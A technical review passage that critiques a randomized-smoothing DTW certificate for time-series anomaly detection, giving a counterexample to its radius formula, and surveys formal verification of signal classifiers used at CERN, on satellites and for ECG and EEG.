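Two of the datasets in the experiments, UCR-1 and UCR-2, appear to be ECGs. They come from an anomaly archive that *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) introduced after finding faults in many older benchmarks. Each has the same number of anomalous samples as an archive file labelled as record 40 of PhysioNet's *Sudden Cardiac Death Holter Database* (2004), which holds long recordings from patients who had sudden cardiac death while wearing the monitor. PhysioNet lists that record's sampling rate as 250 samples per second. The detector's 50-sample window would then cover 0.2 seconds, and w = 4 would allow shifts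 of 16 milliseconds.

Most 0.2-second windows contain no main spike. At 60 to 90 beats per minute, a spike 40 milliseconds wide would touch roughly 24–36% of them. On UCR-1, two of the three detectors had certificates for 69% and 75% of windows, about what we would expect if the certificates covered only windows without a spike. The shares for UCR-2 are lower. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues don't report which windows they certified.

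### An error in the formula

The proof of the formula for e requires finding the signal at distance r from x with the smallest Keogh bound. It assumes that every sample of this signal lies on the edge of the envelope except the one with the largest Δᵢ, which lies outside. Spreading the excess over many samples gives a smaller Keogh bound at the same distance.

A two-sample example shows this. Let Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 1, so R = 1.41 and M = 1, and let r = 2.83. If the first sample moves by 1, the second must move by 2.65 for the total norm to be 2.83. The first then stays within the envelope and the second is 1.65 outside it, so the Keogh bound is 1.65. If both samples move by 2, the norm is the same, but each is only 1 outside the envelope, and the Keogh bound is √2 = 1.41.

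Any movement of norm r consists of a part inside the envelope, with a norm of at most R, and a part outside. By the triangle inequality, the part outside has a norm of at least r − R, and a signal that exceeds every Δᵢ by the same proportion attains this minimum. The published formula agrees with r − R only when M = R, which means that a single sample accounts for the whole of R. Otherwise M is smaller than R and the published radius is too large.

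This error alone doesn't prove that the published certificates are false, because the true DTW distance can be larger than the Keogh bound. The following counterexample, which is not from the paper, does show that the theorem fails. Let x rise by s at every sample for 50 samples, with w = 1. Every Δᵢ is then s, so M = s and R = √50·s, or 7.07s. Let r = √75·s, or 8.66s. The published formula gives

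e = √(1 + 75 − 50)·s − s = 4.1s

Now suppose we keep the first and last samples of x and replace each of the other 48 with the next sample's original value plus 0.25s. Each replaced sample moves by 1.25s, so the ℓ2 distance from x is √(48 × 1.25²)·s = √75·s, which is exactly r.

The DTW distance comes from pairing each altered sample with the original sample that follows it. The 48 differences of 0.25s add 3s² to the sum of squares. The second sample of x must also be paired, and pairing it with the unaltered first sample adds s². The end samples match exactly. The sum is 4s², so the DTW distance is 2s, less than half the published radius.

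If the altered samples move very slightly further, the signal is outside the ℓ2 certificate and a detector can change its answer. One that does so is easy to construct: its score measures how far a signal has moved from x in the direction of this change, and its threshold is r. With s = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius r | 0.87 |
| Published DTW radius | 0.41 |
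| DTW distance at which the alarm goes off | Just over 0.20 |
| r − R | 0.16 |

The formula overstates the radius most for windows in which r is only slightly greater than R. The published radius can then be almost R/M times too large, and R/M can reach √50, or about 7, for a 50-sample window. For the ECG window with only a P wave, the largest possible r, 1.23, gives a published radius of about 0.75, but the correct radius is about 0.4.

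An appendix in *Fortifying Time Series* gives another formula, which it calls conservative. The formula replaces R with the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the envelope. For the ramp, that radius is zero because the first sample is already at the bottom of its envelope. The formula therefore gives e = r = 8.66s, more than four times the distance to the counterexample.

Replacing the formula with r − R would repair the method. The old and new formulas are both positive exactly when r is greater than R, so the error doesn't affect which windows have a certificate. The published shares of certified windows are still correct if the program computed r correctly. The average and maximum radii are wrong, as are the plots of certified accuracy and certified F1. The certified F1 of about 0.5 plotted for satellite data at a DTW radius of 0.2, for example, needs recalculating. Anyone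 who has stored r and R for each window could recalculate it without running the detector again.

### Certified shares

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues tested three existing detectors on eight datasets. Each entry gives the share of test windows with a certificate and the published average radius, for σ = 0.5:

| Dataset | Channels | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (NASA satellite) | 25 | 51%; 0.037 | 51%; 0.039 | 54%; 0.052 |
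| MSL (Mars rover) | 55 | 56%; 0.057 | 62%; 0.056 | 74%; 0.123 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 25 | 78%; 0.083 | 57%; 0.032 | 94%; 0.255 |
| SWAN (space weather) | 38 | 15%; 0.022 | 11%; 0.013 | 71%; 0.227 |
| Credit card payments | 29 | 99.9%; 0.232 | 52%; 0.028 | 92%; 0.105 |
| Water quality | 9 | 95%; 0.070 | 99%; 0.120 | 99%; 0.189 |
| UCR-1 (probably an ECG) | 1 | 69%; 0.177 | 25%; 0.011 | 75%; 0.351 |
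| UCR-2 (probably an ECG) | 1 | 39%; 0.022 | 52%; 0.036 | 46%; 0.033 |

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues attribute the weak results on SMAP and SWAN to their many channels and variable data. Both increase R, since every channel adds its own movements to the total.

These shares include wrong answers as well as right ones. The highest is for COUTA on credit card payments, where smoothing cut the detector's F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003. The chance that it scored a random anomaly above a random normal sample fell from 90% to 30%, worse than guessing. Only 0.17% of the payments are anomalies, so a detector that never raised an alarm could reach 99.8% even on certified accuracy, which counts only right answers.

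More noise increases the certified share, but eventually makes detection worse. For COUTA on UCR-1:

| σ | Certified share | Published average radius | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 0.023 | 0.871 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.177 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.309 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.541 | 0.821 |

Without smoothing, the F1 score was 0.672, so here the defence also improved detection. On the server data, raising σ from 1 to 2 increased the certified share from 83% to 95% but cut the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315.

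Longer windows are harder to certify because more samples contribute to R. On the server data with w = 4, COUTA had certificates for 93% of 10-sample windows, 78% of 50-sample windows and 41% of 200-sample windows. The smoothed detector's F1 score also fell, from 0.671 to 0.440. Allowing longer shifts also reduced the certified share of 200-sample windows, from 49% at w = 2 to 33% at w = 10. At 250 samples per second, a window has to be about 200 samples long to contain a whole heartbeat.

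Certification would also take a lot of computation on a heart monitor. If the window advanced one sample at a time, the device would have to run the detector 250,000 times a second. With an allowed error of 0.1% per window, it could issue an average of up to one false certificate every four seconds.

### Maximum radii that 1,000 samples can't support

Some of the published maximum radii are impossible, even with the published formula for e. That formula never gives a DTW radius greater than r, and r can't exceed 1.23 when σ = 0.5. Yet the largest published radii for DeepSVDDTS are 2.32 on the server data, 2.35 on the Mars rover data and 2.24 on the space weather data. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.25, but COUTA's largest radii on three of five datasets are 0.32, 0.43 and 0.47.

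One possible cause is the formula for sampling error. To certify that no alarm will occur, the program must use one of the 1,000 observed scores as a reliable upper bound on the true percentile b. The q-th lowest score exceeds b if at most q − 1 scores are at or below b, so the formula should sum the probabilities of having 0 to q − 1 such scores. The printed formula sums from 1 to q instead. Chiang and colleagues print the same sum in their 2020 paper.

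This slip has little effect for most values of q, but a large one when q = n, which selects the highest score. The printed sum then includes the case in which all n scores fall below the percentile, which is when the highest score fails as a bound. The sum is then practically 1 for any high percentile. If all 1,000 scores were below the alarm threshold, a program that followed this formula could report an almost unlimited r.

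The largest published radii at both noise levels are about 4.7σ, which corresponds to a percentile of about 99.9999%. A valid bound on that percentile would require around five million noisy copies. These radii are consistent with a program that uses the highest score as a bound and stops searching near that percentile, but confirming this would require checking the code.

If this is the cause, it affects only windows whose 1,000 scores are all on the same side of the threshold. Some certified shares would then also be too high, because a window with an R of 2, for example, could receive a certificate that 1,000 copies can't support. Recalculating the radii therefore requires checking r as well as replacing the formula for e.

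### F1 under attack

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also attacked COUTA with the DTW method of Belkhouja and colleagues, allowing a DTW distance of 1. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence | ℓ2 defence | DTW defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water quality | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
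| UCR-1 (probably an ECG) | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

*Fortifying Time Series* presents these results as evidence that guarantees based on DTW are essential. But the smoothed detector decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the median score with the threshold, and uses R, M and e only afterwards, to calculate the radius. The F1 score is therefore the same for every w tested.

The DTW certificate therefore can't explain the advantage over the ℓ2 defence. If both defences used the same noise, denoiser and threshold, they would make the same decisions apart from sampling error, since a median above the threshold is a majority vote for an alarm. The difference must come from something else, such as the threshold or the way the ℓ2 version combined the scores. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues don't describe their ℓ2 version in enough detail to tell.

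The certificates also don't cover attacks of this size at the default noise level of σ = 0.5. COUTA's largest published radius at that level on any of the four datasets is 0.53, well below the limit of 1. Its average certified radii range from 0.02 to 0.23 in the results of Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, although they say that the limit exceeds an average certified radius of 0.5.

The F1 scores need careful reading because they are "point-adjusted", which usually means that flagging any one sample of an anomaly counts as detecting all of it. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues explain in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector* that researchers make this adjustment because an anomaly is an event that can last for many samples.

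Each test recording in the UCR archive is meant to contain one anomaly. If UCR-1 has only one, about 620 samples long, a detector either gets full credit for it or scores zero. All three versions scored above zero under attack, so by this measure they all found the anomaly and differ only in their number of false alarms. An F1 score of 0.948 corresponds to about 70 wrongly flagged samples out of roughly 44,000 normal ones, 0.761 to about 390, and 0.084 to about 13,500. On UCR-1, the recording with the largest reported improvement, the attack caused false alarms but apparently didn't prevent any version from detecting the anomaly.

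## Formal verification of classifiers for working instruments, 2025–2026

Formal verification can prove that a small neural network gives the same answer for every input in a set, without taking votes over noisy copies or bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. Two recent studies of working instruments show that such proofs are hard to extend to a whole signal classifier. A September 2025 study of satellites verified two ten-neuron networks, but not the processing that prepares their input. An April 2026 study at the particle physics laboratory CERN attacked its classifier but did not verify it, because standard verifiers don't handle the way the program normalises its signal.

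### Carrying an interval through one layer

Consider a network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 and two units:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network picks class A if a is larger than b. Here a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so the margin is 1.

If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Their sum is at least 1.1 and their difference at most 0.9. The margin is therefore at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, which proves that no permitted input changes the class.

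With a limit of 0.3, the same calculation gives a ≥ 0.9 and b ≤ 1.1. The lower bound on the margin is −0.2, which doesn't prove robustness. Interval arithmetic ignores that a and b can't reach these bounds at the same time, because a is lowest when x₁ is low and b is highest when x₁ is high.

Splitting the problem by whether the second ReLU is on or off gives the exact answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
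- If x₁ < x₂, then b = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

No attack within 0.3 can succeed. The true ℓ∞ radius of this network is 0.5, but intervals can only certify up to 0.25.

A linear relaxation avoids the split. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For b, this upper bound is 1.1 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)/1.2. Subtracting it from a, while keeping x₁ and x₂ as variables, gives a margin of at least 0.35, close to the exact value of 0.4.

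### Complete and incomplete methods

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A complete method always reaches a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time, while an incomplete method, such as interval propagation or a single linear relaxation, may reach neither. Leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which computes bounds and, if these are inconclusive, splits the problem into smaller ones.

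Complete methods run out of time because each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, ran the solver Marabou on a handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 50 units, allowing ten minutes per sample. Marabou timed out on 954 of 1,800 queries, and on more than three quarters for larger networks.

Incomplete methods are faster, but their bounds get looser with each layer. In the same study, the incomplete verifier ERAN took about 0.2 seconds per digit on the smallest network and 19 seconds on one with eight layers of 200 units. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02, it verified 68.5% of digits on the smallest network and 0.5% on the eight-layer one.

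Long recordings make both problems worse. A convolutional network has a ReLU for every filter at every time step, so a longer input adds more ReLUs. A recurrent network applies the same layer once per sample, so a verifier has to treat a 3,000-sample ECG as 3,000 layers. If each step widened the interval by just 1%, the last interval would be about nine trillion times as wide as the first. Many recurrent networks also use smooth gates, which solvers for piecewise-linear functions can only approximate.

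Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, represented the input set as a star set, which preserves relations between variables that intervals lose. A star set consists of a centre plus weighted basis vectors, with linear limits on the weights. A linear layer transforms the centre and the vectors exactly, and every output still depends on the same weights. Pal et al. applied this method to variable-length recordings from batteries and turbine engines. Their networks estimate remaining charge or working life, so they checked whether the estimate stays within permitted limits, not whether a class changes.

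### Aligning a crystal at the Large Hadron Collider

The beams in CERN's Large Hadron Collider have a halo of stray particles that can damage equipment or heat a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. A bent crystal can steer the halo into an absorber, but only within a very narrow range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. When the crystal starts to steer (or "channel") the halo, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber rise to a sharp peak.

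Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied the network that helps operators read the signals recorded during alignment. It labels each window of the two-channel recording as channelling, no channelling or partial well, a weaker effect that operators don't want. Experts had labelled 1,689 windows, and the network classified 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly. A false report of channelling could end the search at a poor angle, and missed channelling could force operators to repeat the scan. Alignment normally uses low-intensity beams, which limits the danger.

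The threat here is noise, not a hacker, and the worst permitted perturbation stands in for an unlucky disturbance. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both together. Fink and colleagues therefore write the change at time t in channel c as

δ = s · (0.10 · u + 0.02 · v)

where s is the channel's standard deviation and u and v lie between −1 and 1. Both channels share the same u at each moment, but each has its own v. The limits of 0.10 and 0.02 are meant as a cautious upper estimate of the noise in normal recordings.

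Each reading can change by up to 12% of its channel's standard deviation, but the two changes can differ by at most 4%. An ordinary ℓ∞ limit of 12% would let them differ by up to 24%. The 4% limit is important because channelling itself moves the two readings in opposite directions.

### Normalisation inside the model

Before classifying a window, the program normalises each channel by its own mean and standard deviation and pads the front with zeros to 630 samples. Standard attack tools alter the values after these steps, just before they enter the network. Fink and colleagues prove that this can create inputs that no recording could produce. For example, every normalised channel has a mean of zero, and changing a single value makes the mean nonzero.

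They solved this by adding a layer in front of the network that applies the noise formula, the normalisation and the padding. The attack tool adjusts u and v, and the layer computes the network's input from them.

This makes attacks realistic, but proofs remain difficult. The normalisation squares values, takes a root and divides by a number that depends on the input, and most verifiers need specially written bounds for such steps. Crude bounds are possible. If every sample can change by up to 0.12 standard deviations, the mean moves by at most 0.12, and the new standard deviation is between 88% and 112% of the old one. A peak 3 standard deviations high could then be anywhere from 2.46 to 3.68 after normalisation. That interval is about five times as wide as the noise before the signal reaches the first layer.

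The network's size is another obstacle. Its two convolutional layers have 256 and 160 channels at each of 630 time steps, or 262,080 ReLUs in all. Fink and colleagues did not prove anything about this network's robustness. Interval propagation is incomplete, as the two-unit example shows, although they describe it as complete.

### What the attacks found

Fink and colleagues ran projected gradient descent with two tools, Foolbox and ART. They then passed each supposed adversarial example through the real processing steps to see whether it still worked. The table gives the share of windows that survived the attack:

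| Attack | Tool | According to the tool | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model of noise and processing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Full model of noise and processing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation held fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding ignored | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary ℓ∞ limit, with processing | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary ℓ∞ limit, without processing | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

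Ignoring the padding makes the tool's own figure of 71.6% too low, because many of its successes relied on altering the padding. It also makes the checked figure of 91.9% too high, because the search spent effort on changes that can't happen.

Foolbox also found more adversarial examples than ART under the same noise limits and attack settings. The true share of robust windows is therefore at most 79.4%, and a better attack could lower that bound. The last two rows probably describe a wider set of perturbations, because the check as described covers the padding and each channel's limit but doesn't require most of the noise to be shared.

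Further training on adversarial examples raised the surviving share from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% when the noise limits were twice as large. Accuracy on unaltered windows rose slightly, to 94.3%. Fink and colleagues used projected gradient descent for both the training and the test, so a different attack might succeed more often.

### Extending an attack by one sample

Operators watch how the class probabilities change during a scan, so a single wrong window may look like a glitch, while a long run of them is more likely to mislead. On one recorded scan, Fink and colleagues found a single perturbation that changed the predicted class from channelling to partial well in all the targeted windows, 190 to 205, with the probabilities changing smoothly.

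They also asked when such a run must end. Each window drops the oldest sample of the previous one and adds a new one. Once an altered window has fooled the network, the samples it shares with the next window are fixed, so the attacker can change only the new one. The run can continue exactly when some permitted change to that sample makes the network misclassify the next window too. Proving that the run ends means proving that no such change exists, which is an ordinary local robustness question.

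This question should be much easier than the original one because the new sample has only two readings, one per channel, while a full window has up to 1,260. A verifier could divide a two-dimensional region into many small pieces and bound the network's output on each, which is infeasible in 1,260 dimensions. Normalisation would still complicate the bounds, since the new sample affects the mean and standard deviation of the whole window.

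However, the result applies only to one altered window. A different perturbation of the earlier samples might keep the network misclassifying for longer. To guarantee that no such run lasts more than five windows, a verifier would have to cover every permitted perturbation of all the samples in six consecutive windows at once.

### A certificate for the average over a stream

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, took a different approach to overlapping windows. They add random noise to each item in a stream and run the network once per prediction, instead of many times as in ordinary smoothing. If each window contains w items and the average perturbation per item has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the expected average accuracy falls by at most

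w · erf(ε / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The bound does not depend on the length of the stream. It holds even if the attacker can alter an item again each time it appears in a new window.

The proof changes one item at a time. Each change can lower the expected accuracy by no more than the difference between the noise distributions around the old and new items. Every item appears in at most w windows, which explains the factor w.

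In the human-activity test, an item is five seconds of data, with 250 readings from each of six motion-sensor channels, and a window holds two items. With σ = 10 and an average perturbation of norm 1, accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points. This bound depends heavily on the choice of item. If each time step counted as an item, the same window would contain 500 items, and the same perturbation spread evenly over them would give a bound of 126 points, which is useless because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100.

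An average is also a weak guarantee for a medical monitor. Eight per cent of a day is almost two hours, and an attacker could concentrate all the errors on the one episode that matters.

### Friction in a satellite's reaction wheels

A satellite turns by changing the speed of spinning discs called reaction wheels, and a failed wheel can end the satellite's mission. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that checks a wheel's speed and friction for early signs of failure. The program distinguishes four confidential types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

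The program splits friction into a part proportional to speed and a part that doesn't depend on speed, called dry friction. It detects occasional jumps in dry friction and sorts them by size. A rise followed by a similar fall goes into a histogram for anomaly C, and the remaining jumps go into a histogram for anomaly D. Two networks, each with one layer of ten ReLU units, take the histograms as input and return either "no anomaly" or an urgency level. Simple thresholds handle anomalies A and B.

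A full proof would need every histogram that a perturbed recording could produce. Longuet and colleagues considered this infeasible, because the processing is complex Python code. They approximated it instead:

1. Perturb the recording ten times and compute the ten histograms.
2. Note the lowest and highest value in each bin. These limits form an envelope.
3. Ask Marabou whether any histogram inside the envelope gets a different class.

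*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version of the Marabou solver. Each recording needs three queries, one for each of the other classes, with 13 constraints on 60 variables. These networks are so small that Marabou always reaches a definite answer.

Only the third step is a proof, since the first two rely on sampling. For a bin whose value varies continuously, an eleventh noisy copy has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. It may not fall far outside, since using 100 copies widened the envelope by only about 2%. But random copies are weak evidence of what a deliberate attacker could do.

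The envelope can also include histograms that no recording would produce. For random noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram that changed one recording's classification from C1 to C2. This proves that the network isn't robust across the envelope, but not that noise of this size could cause the error. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

They tested six kinds of perturbation:

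| Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Least harmful of the three noises at similar strength |
| Gaussian noise | More missed anomalies when strong |
| Poisson noise | Most harmful; the network could miss up to 100% of anomalies when strong |
| Slow linear drift | Little effect |
| Missing data, 0.1–50% | Little effect on most classes |
| Scaling of the whole signal | Above 2%, often changes the urgency level; much less effect on detection |

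### Why the broader analysis covers only anomaly C

Longuet and colleagues also looked for rules that guarantee the network's answer for any histogram that meets them, not just for those near a given recording. They calculated a weighted sum for each histogram by multiplying each bin's value by its position and adding the results. Using Marabou, they proved that the network returns C1 for every histogram that stays within the bin limits for C1 and has a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83. The guarantee for C3 requires a sum between 2.56 and 4.29. The guarantee for "No C" requires a sum between 0.51 and 1, along with limits on the averages of neighbouring bins.

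These proofs don't depend on sampled envelopes. If a perturbed recording's histogram satisfies the rule, its class can't change. The rules leave out 11% of the C1 histograms in the data, 1.3% of the "no C" histograms and none of the C3 histograms.

They found no such rule for C2 or for any class of anomaly D, so the analysis covers only part of anomaly C. The bin limits of the C classes overlap, and the weighted sum alone didn't separate C2 from the others. For D, the program itself mislabels 19% of D2 recordings as D3 and 14% of D3 recordings as D2, so simple rules that separate these urgency levels may not exist.

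### Heart, brain and power-grid classifiers

There is little comparable work on physiological signals. The closest is by Baninajjar and colleagues, who verified small networks trained separately for each patient. Of these networks, 14 recognise abnormal heartbeats and 23 detect seizures from two pairs of EEG electrodes.

| Classifier | Input values | Hidden layers | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
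| Satellite wheel | One histogram | 10 units | Complete, on sampled envelopes |
| Heartbeats | 320 | 3 filters, then 40 units | Incomplete |
| Seizures | 2,048 | 3 and 5 filters, then 40 units | Incomplete |
| Crystal alignment | 1,260 | 256 and 160 filters | None; attacks only |

Baninajjar and colleagues made the networks easier to verify by setting as many weights as possible to zero after training, without changing the answer for any recording in a validation set. Having fewer nonzero weights tightens the bounds. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for heartbeats.

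The incomplete verifiers could then certify up to 24 times as many EEG recordings and up to 34 times as many ECG recordings, but from a low base. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy, and the EEG network with the 24-fold increase had an accuracy of 82.5%, so the original network's certified accuracy was at most 3.4%. The corresponding maximum for the ECG networks is 2.7%. The largest ℓ∞ limits were 0.01 for EEG and 0.2 for ECG, in the units of the network's input. The published run times are for handwritten digits only, where the slower of the two verifiers took between 0.6 and 335 seconds per image.

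Wearables and implants often run a compressed version of the original network, and a certificate for the original does not cover the compressed version. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024), a later paper by the same team, uses linear relaxations to prove that one network is right whenever the other is, for every input within a given distance of a chosen input. If the original is certified at that distance, such a proof for the compressed version certifies it too.

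The method analysed both networks together, so its bounds accounted for the two receiving the same input. For one set of digit networks, this made the range of possible differences 98.7% narrower than separate analysis did. A manufacturer needs proof that the new version is right whenever the original is. On the EEG and ECG data, this was proved less often than the converse for pruned and lower-precision versions, but more often for ECG networks trained to imitate the original. The number of proofs fell as the permitted perturbation grew, either because the networks really differed more or because the bounds became looser.

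For power grids, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) presents a method that treats each ReLU as an on/off choice in an optimisation problem. The method can prove that a classifier gives the same label, safe or unsafe, to every operating condition in a continuous range. For larger medical networks, researchers still mostly rely on testing. For example, the 2026 seizure audit *RobustSeiz* covers four detectors in 444 runs and measures how they fail under noise, changes in recording conditions and small deliberate perturbations, but its results guarantee nothing about untested perturbations.
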